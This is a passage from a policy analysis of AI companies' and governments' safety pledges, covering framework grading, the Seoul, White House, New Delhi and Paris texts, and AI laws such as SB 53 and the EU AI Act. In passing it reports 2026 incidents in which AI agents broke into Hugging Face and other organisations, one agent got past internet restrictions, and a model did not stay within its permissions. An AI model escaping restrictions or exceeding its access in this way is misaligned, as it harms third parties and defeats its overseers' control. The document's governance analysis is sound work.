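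Some of the lowest scores were for things the Seoul text specifically mentions. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. Many used terms such as "meaningful uplift", meaning that a model gives an attacker real help, without defining "meaningful". If 10% of novices completed a step in making a weapon without a model and 18% completed it with one, a company could call the eight-point difference meaningful or not, and outsiders could not prove it wrong. Companies also scored poorly on preventing a loss of control over their models, with a median of 6%.

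Companies scored only slightly better on the promise to stop. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, which might exclude a danger that a rival's model already posed.

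The grading standard is deliberately higher than the Seoul text, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that companies broke 82% of their promises. The standard comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the graders, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The grades cover only what companies wrote, so a company that is careful in private can score badly and one that ignores its own policy can score well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

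xAI's draft had also included specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking skill, and the final framework that August no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may revise its public text for good reasons, but xAI gave no clear justification for the changes.

### Follow-through on the White House commitments

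Evidence on what companies did comes from an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The Seoul text repeats nearly all of them as "current best practices", including outside testing and the protection of model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. Ten of the 20 Seoul signatories had already made these commitments to the White House, so this part of the Seoul text added little for them.

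In the peer-reviewed paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, looked for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

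The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, much of the difference reflects what companies were already doing rather than any effect of the commitments.

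The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the lower figure must be right. Of the three indicators, three companies met two and 11 met none, so the remaining two companies can have met only one each. That makes 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%.

The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they had no models that produced either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American safety institute.

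A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they changed because of a promise. Without such reports, outsiders have to guess what effect the promises had.

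### Anthropic's revised pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to do this on its own in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now includes pausing among its recommendations for the whole industry, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the company explicitly does not commit to following these recommendations alone. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

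The change was less sudden than it seemed. The previous version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Anthropic has also revised the policy often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from version 3.0 onwards.

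Whether the revision broke the Seoul promise depends on how one reads the clause about changing approaches. The clause covers all eight parts of the promise, and Anthropic explained its decision publicly, so the company can argue that it complied. But the clause is about ways of reaching the three outcomes, the first of which is that companies manage their risks effectively, and the promise to stop has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. The reading that the revision broke the promise is closer to the text's purpose, but no court or other body is responsible for deciding.

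Anthropic has a serious argument that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, less careful developers may build equally powerful models. But in a close race, no company has a lead. If every company pledged to stop only when it had one, none would have to stop when competition was fiercest, which is when they would be most tempted to cut corners.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but it leaves the grading to seven outside experts. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the idea of a joint pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither company has said what would start such a pause or who would decide when it ended.

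### The pauses of 2026

Within months of these retreats, both companies did stop some of their work.

| Company | What went wrong | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | One type of training for its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of that type, until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April | Outside hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training, for several weeks |
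| OpenAI | An agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests | The public release planned for October |

OpenAI gave its account of the summer pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported on the cancelled release. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that escaped its restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

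The incidents best explain most of these decisions. The Seoul promise was more than two years old, but the companies paused within weeks of learning about the breaches. Anthropic's case is especially telling because it paused about six months after withdrawing its pledge to do so. Under the Seoul text, companies should also assess risks beforehand and stop if they can't control them, but in July, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems.

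One decision fits the Seoul text better, because the company was responding to a threshold it had set in advance. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework, and it paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. But OpenAI had its framework before Seoul, so the summit deserves little of the credit.

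OpenAI's next actions show how much discretion the promise leaves to companies. In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and two days later it began to release the model, reserving the most powerful hacking tools for a small group of testers. This may have been consistent with the Seoul text, which allows a release if the company judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment that they did.

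The law probably played a smaller part. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents and can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but the law does not require anyone to stop training. Breaking into other people's computers, though, can lead to lawsuits and investigations. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating leading AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A senator opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September. Fear of regulators may well have made pausing seem wiser.

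The frameworks may still have helped in ways that outsiders can't see. Staff who had already planned for dangerous models would have known what to shut down and whom to call. But showing that the summit itself mattered would require evidence such as internal records in which managers cited the Seoul promise when they decided to stop.

### The New Delhi commitments

The next company promises were much milder. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket made what the Indian government called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements with two core promises.

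The first commitment is to share anonymous, combined data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and productivity, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The second is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", or tests of how well AI works in different languages and settings. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the initiative as the start of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

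The second promise could help with safety, since in the Network's joint exercise, jailbreaks worked much better in some languages than in others. But a company could also keep it by testing whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Telugu, which would help farmers without reducing severe risks.

Compliance will be difficult to check for the same reason it was with the White House commitments. "Strengthening" has no obvious endpoint, and many companies already test their models in several languages because they want to sell them abroad. A fair test would compare the languages and types of risk each company covered before February 2026 with those it covered a year later.

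### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies that had also signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

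These promises address gaps in the companies' frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero for internal audit, and Anthropic scored highest of the six signatories at 25%. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% for external audit. Only OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic had substantial oversight by a board committee or similar body. If the six companies keep their promises, their scores in these areas should rise sharply, which makes the accord easier to check than most voluntary pledges.

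The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer would check only whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could approve a company that had followed a bad policy.

The accord came after a summer of incidents, calls from the companies' own leaders to slow down, and the start of the federal investigation. Companies facing that much pressure might have hired auditors without an accord. Even if every signatory complies, it will be difficult to separate the accord's effect from the effect of those pressures.

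### Whether any pledge includes foreign researchers

None of these pledges clearly obliges a company to work with researchers in other countries. The Seoul text refers repeatedly to "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Under that text, companies assessing risks should consider tests by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For an American company, that wording gives the US government a say in whether a British government institute counts as an appropriate body. Two years after the text was agreed, the White House asked companies to delay sharing models with UK AISI.

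The Seoul companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as academics and civil society groups take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep the promise by saying so.

Some frameworks go further. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic committed to sharing worrying findings about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with organisations such as AI safety institutes. That could include foreign institutes, but Anthropic would choose which ones. G42 promised to share its more detailed information with the government of the United Arab Emirates, where it is based.

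The White House accord requires an outside auditor, but all six companies could presumably choose an American one. They would have good reason to if June's export rules returned.

The New Delhi commitment on languages comes closest to including people abroad, because companies need native speakers to test their models properly. International companies and Indian developers are also supposed to work together on the other New Delhi commitment, on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. But a company can test its model in other languages by hiring native speakers as contractors to grade its answers, without sharing its test methods or letting them publish their findings. Those contractors would have less access than Kenya's annotators had in the Network's joint exercises, and no say in what the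 company tested next.

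## Whether governments kept their summit commitments

Only one of the main promises governments made at the four AI summits had a deadline. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU set out to propose shared limits on dangerous AI capabilities before the Paris summit the following February. They have still not agreed on any. The other promises were so loose that they would have been hard to break.

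| Promise | Deadline | What followed by November 2026 | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023: support an inclusive research network | None | The Network, with ten members and three joint exercises | Partly; Britain launched its institute at the summit itself |
| Seoul, 2024: cooperate on safety science | None | The same Network | Partly; several institutes already had agreements with each other |
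| Seoul, 2024: propose shared risk thresholds | February 2025 | No shared thresholds | Apparently not |
| Paris, 2025: make AI inclusive and sustainable | None | A platform for public-interest AI and some research on energy and jobs | Mostly; the text announces projects that had already begun |
| New Delhi, 2026: spread access to AI | None | Voluntary projects, too recent to judge | Mostly; India prepared the projects for the summit |

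### Research and safety science

Governments kept the Bletchley promise, at least if it is read loosely. Almost no country had a safety institute in November 2023, and two years later nine members of the Network had tested models together in ten languages. It is less clear how much of this the declaration caused.

Canada had no AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit but opened one a year later (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Months earlier, Canadian and British ministers had agreed that their institutes would work together. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes this agreement as building on the Bletchley Declaration, which shows that officials remembered the declaration and found it useful to cite. But ministers routinely link new agreements to older ones,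 and Canada might well have founded an institute anyway, since its neighbour and closest allies were doing so.

A smaller group, ten countries and the EU, made the promise on safety science in Seoul and launched the Network six months later, which is quick for an international project. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Network was supposed to expand on agreements that pairs of institutes had already made. So the institutes would probably have cooperated without the Seoul statement, though perhaps only in pairs.

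The Seoul group also wanted to share information and monitor harms and safety incidents, but it has achieved much less on these goals than on joint testing. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations over the summer, four of the Seoul countries and the European Commission were among those still calling for a shared way to report serious incidents.

### The missed deadline

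The Seoul ministers wanted to agree on thresholds for severe risks, much as companies do in their own frameworks. These risks included models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. The group was almost as broad as the one at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland were missing, but Mexico and New Zealand joined, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part.

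If governments had agreed on numerical thresholds, outsiders could have held companies to them. Instead, companies that set their own limits can decide for themselves how much help to an attacker is "meaningful".

None of the six priorities in the Paris statement concerns thresholds. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 wanted states to meet when models cross "capability thresholds", but Hindustan Times (2026) noted that they did not specify any. The declaration France organised in November 2026 has no shared risk limits either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

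Ministers promised only to aim for proposals, so they may not have technically broken their word, and some officials may have worked on thresholds in private. But companies had the same deadline for publishing their own thresholds, and eleven had published frameworks by about the time of the Paris summit. The governments had a harder job because 27 of them had to agree, whereas each company could set its own limits, and because nobody knows how to measure some of these risks well. The politics had also changed. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the French hosts were more interested in investment and access to AI than in catastrophic risk.

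### Why the US and Britain refused to sign in Paris

Representatives of more than 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025, and about 60 countries signed the final statement. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office released the text as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", encourage innovation, protect jobs, limit environmental harm and cooperate on governance.

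They also announced a platform to support public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. Much of this is written in the past tense (founding members had already "launched" the platform), so a government could keep most of the promise by signing it. The platform may help poorer countries get data and computing power, but nothing in the priorities or projects would help them test a frontier model.

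China, Japan, Canada, Italy and the United Arab Emirates signed the Paris summit statement, The Logic reported, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson found the British reason more sensible and suspected that the American one had more to do with China, whose company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and very capable model.

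Vance's objection doesn't fit the text well, because the statement imposes no rules on anyone. It makes more sense as a refusal to endorse a direction for AI policy. Not signing a harmless document would let a new administration show, without giving anything up, that it had dropped its predecessor's approach to AI.

Britain's stated reason is also hard to accept in full. The text was vague about global governance, but so was the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had organised. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public disagreement with Washington so early in Trump's term.

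### The American institute's new job

The US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that national security had become a cover for censorship and regulation.

After the institute was renamed CAISI, it kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models for skills in hacking and in making biological and chemical weapons. But it also gained two tasks that fit badly with an inclusive research network. It had to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and help protect American companies from foreign regulation that the US government considered burdensome.

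The second task is awkward for the Network because the EU's seat belongs to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. CAISI has a duty to resist some of the rules in that Act, yet it discusses how to test models with the office that enforces them. They can still agree on how to score a hacking test, but it would be understandable if they were more careful about what they told each other.

The United States has greatly changed its view of what safety research is for, but it still belongs to the Network and funds safety research, so it has not broken the Bletchley research clause.

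### The New Delhi declaration

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. The declaration is entirely voluntary and covers seven themes, including access to AI, skills, science, economic growth and "secure and trusted" AI.

One of its projects, the Trusted AI Commons, is relevant to safety research. It is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use and adapt. This would provide the second level of participation, shared test methods, and could be quite useful to a country such as Nigeria that has no way to join the Network. Another project, a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, deals with access to computing power and other basic resources. The declaration sets no amounts or deadlines for contributions, so a country that contributed nothing would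 still be meeting its commitment.

American officials rejected global governance of AI at the same summit but still signed the text. They apparently did not consider it a form of governance, and they were probably right.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much more specific text at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with the summer's incidents, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. It then makes three requests:

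- Companies should have transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
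- UN member states should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, but other leaders can still sign.

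The second request is the clearest statement on shared testing that governments have written since Bletchley. "Countries across all regions" is far more definite than "internationally inclusive", and access to capacity and expertise would cover shared methods, staff and perhaps computing power. But "trusted evaluation" could mean that a Kenyan official receives a report from testers in London, or that Kenyan scientists test the model themselves. The first request is similarly unclear. It would give "qualified evaluators" access to unreleased models without specifying who decides which evaluators are qualified, or whether foreigners can qualify.

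Asking companies to make testing mandatory is also odd, because testing remains voluntary until a legislature requires it. The signatories could pass such laws themselves, and the EU already has some of the necessary powers. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, similarly argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US could already act against companies under European AI law and existing laws against hacking.

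Spielkamp is right that governments shouldn't wait. But enforcing European law would not give Kenya or Moldova any testers, so his proposal is no substitute for the second request.

The day after the launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

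### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 politicians, company leaders and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of whom joined by video. France had not signed the Call for Control at its launch, but seven weeks later the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cited both it and the companies' Seoul commitments approvingly.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the new text, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Sabah (2026), which took the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, also includes four research and civil society groups, among them SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter. Global News may have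 mistaken attendance for support, since Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, but Japan could also have joined later because the list was open to new names.

Every state on the list except France had already signed the Call for Control. The companies were the more important addition, although Google and Meta were missing.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the Network's work, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have a way to shut them down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify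 who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The repository would help countries without testers. An official in Rwanda who wants to compare two models currently has to work through company reports that use different tests and terms. Results in one format would make the first level of participation, published findings, much more useful. The Paris Call offers less at the higher levels. ABC Color mentions no money, training or computing power for countries that want to run their own tests, and no right to see a model before release. The Call for Control is more ambitious on this point, though the Paris Call is more detailed on almost everything else.

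Relying on the Network is also a problem because only two of its ten members, Canada and France, were among the first signatories. Britain, which coordinates the Network, attended the meeting without signing. The Network can still supply good test methods, but most of its members have not promised to help with this framework.

France's presidency did not announce a timetable or penalties, Libnanews (2026) reported. The text also gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. He may be too pessimistic about the repository, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies have added nothing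 to it. His worry is fair for the shutdown mechanisms, because outsiders can't inspect them.

Ten companies joined governments in the statement on testing at Bletchley in 2023, and 16 made international commitments in Seoul. The French presidency therefore gave the Paris Call too much credit when it described it as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for an international response to these risks.

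### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

The G20 summit had added nothing to these promises by the end of November 2026 because leaders were not due to meet in Miami until 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

The main AI text going to the leaders, the Carolina Principles, took the opposite approach. This American framework encourages governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with companies when assessing technology. G20 ministers backed it at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September. China and Russia were among its supporters, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). InfoCom writes that all 20 members agreed, but Washington had announced that it would not invite South Africa to any meeting during the US presidency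 of the G20, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20*. The framework probably had the support of all invited members rather than all 20.

Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU belong to the G20, and their leaders signed the Call for Control later the same month. They therefore formally supported one text against new regulators and another in favour of exploring a new international institution. The two aren't strictly contradictory, because the principles in the first presumably concern national agencies. But it would be difficult to pursue both energetically, and governments that sign both can still favour either.

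Even the adoption of the principles was uncertain. G20 foreign ministers ended a meeting in Atlanta on 31 October without a joint statement, mainly because they disagreed over wars, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to broker a global agreement on AI.

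### Do states sign what costs them least?

If states sign more readily when they have less to give up, the vaguest texts should have the most signatures, and the states with the most to lose should be missing from the more specific ones.

| Text | What it asked of governments | Countries at first count | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Support research and keep cooperating | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
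| Seoul thresholds, 2024 | Propose shared limits within nine months | 27 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Pursue broad aims | About 60 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Join voluntary projects | Nearly 90, including some organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Share incident reports and testing capacity; explore a new institution | 20 | No | No | No |
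| Paris Call, 2026 | Build common evaluations and warning systems; clarify liability | 6 | No | No | No |

The totals fit the claim, but they are weak evidence because the hosts invited a different set of countries each time. Bletchley had 28 countries because Britain wanted a small meeting. The Paris Call is easier to judge. Ten countries had a leader or minister at the meeting, including France and the United States, which was represented by its Treasury secretary, and six of the ten signed.

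Most of the countries that signed the Call for Control at its launch were asking for tests that other countries' companies would have to undergo. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul safety commitments, 16 at the summit and four later. Seventeen of them have their headquarters in the United States, China, South Korea or France, none of which signed the Call at its launch. The other three are based in countries that did: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

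Iceland and Moldova may still be sincere in their request, because they would suffer from a dangerous model as much as anyone and can't regulate the companies that might build one. But signing required little of them, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many governments would accept a burden of their own.

How much a summit text requires does not fully explain whether a government signs it. The United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which required almost nothing, although it had signed the more demanding Seoul text nine months earlier. American companies had at least as much to lose from Seoul's shared thresholds as from the Paris statement about digital divides. The US administration had changed between the two summits. A year after Paris, the new administration signed the New Delhi declaration, so it did not object to all vague summit texts.

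Canada and France are a different kind of counterexample because both have a leading developer and still signed the Paris Call, which includes promises on outside evaluation and liability. Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before. The two countries' companies also signed, which suggests that the companies did not expect a heavy burden or thought it would fall mostly on larger American rivals. Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting but was not among the first signatories, although it has no frontier company to protect.

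The claim works better if the burden of signing includes the effect on a government's relations with others. Britain said it refused the Paris statement because it was too vague, then a year later signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer. It also stayed off the launch lists of the Call for Control and the Paris Call, which were much more specific, so vagueness can't explain its record. By the autumn of 2026, Britain had been negotiating with Washington for weeks to keep its early access to American models, and Burnham hoped to bring the United States into an agreement of his own. Signing a text that Trump's government opposed could have put both at risk, even if the text required very little of Britain.

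## How a commitment to inclusive research could be enforced

Governments have four main ways to make a promise like the one at Bletchley more enforceable. They can pass domestic laws, sign contracts, reserve benefits for participants, or set up an international body. Each can be assessed by whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, what the penalty is for a breach, and whether it obliges anyone to share across borders. The AI laws already passed cover most of these points adequately, but not cross-border sharing.

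### Domestic law

A company can ignore or rewrite a safety framework that it published voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earns more than $500 million a year to publish a framework and follow it. The company still writes its own rules and can weaken them, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can take it to court.

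New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works similarly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two laws, since all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

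The EU's AI Act goes further by setting duties of its own. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Companies that don't follow the code must show in some other way that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

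| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What it requires | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
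| Who checks | The AI Office, which can test models itself | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office |
| What a breach costs | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Must anyone share with foreign institutes? | No | No | No |

A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, far more than California's $1 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's power to impose such fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can also test a model itself, either because a company's documents don't show whether it complies or to investigate a severe risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can request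 access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. MLex reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that a draft of the detailed rules also covered model weights and the servers that run the model.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the summer's break-ins by AI agents the law's first enforcement test. By October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that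 her officials had learned of some incidents from the press and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as a duty under the Act, which slightly overstates it. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models and try to make them misbehave, but the requirement to use outside experts comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code allows exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

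The law may also not apply when it would be most useful, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with Stan's statement that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers dispute that the rules would apply even then. If they are right, the AI Office can demand access to a model only once it is on sale.

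None of these laws gives a foreign institute a right to test a model. The EU comes closest, because its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, and the Commission can use panel members as evaluators. But these evaluators work for the Commission, so an institute in Nairobi, for example, can't use the European law to get access for itself.

American export controls could also conflict with an EU demand for access to an American model. If the US government refused a licence, as it could have in June 2026, the company would have to break either US or EU law or leave the European market. The EU could keep the model out of Europe, but it could not ensure that anyone there tested it.

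The American state laws may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a presidential order from December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but that Congress has passed no law to override them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of what the three state laws do. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California wants to do more, and on 18 November it published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif.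 As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

### Contracts, and the example of influenza

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used contracts to make companies share with countries that have no claim on them under domestic law. The WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collect influenza viruses, which vaccine makers need. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia objected to giving away viruses for vaccines that its people might not be able to afford.

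After four years of negotiations, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The resolution is not binding, but its two standard contracts are. One commits laboratories in WHO's influenza network to share viruses and not to seek patents on them. The other covers anyone outside the network who wants a sample, including vaccine makers.

A vaccine maker has to accept at least two of six options before it gets a virus:

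- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it;
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price;
- donate an agreed quantity of antiviral medicine;
- reserve an agreed quantity of antiviral medicine at an affordable price;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it without charging royalties.

The percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. A company that had chosen the first two options at 10% and then produced 300 million doses in a pandemic would have to donate 30 million doses and sell WHO another 30 million cheaply. If it refused, WHO could take it to binding arbitration.

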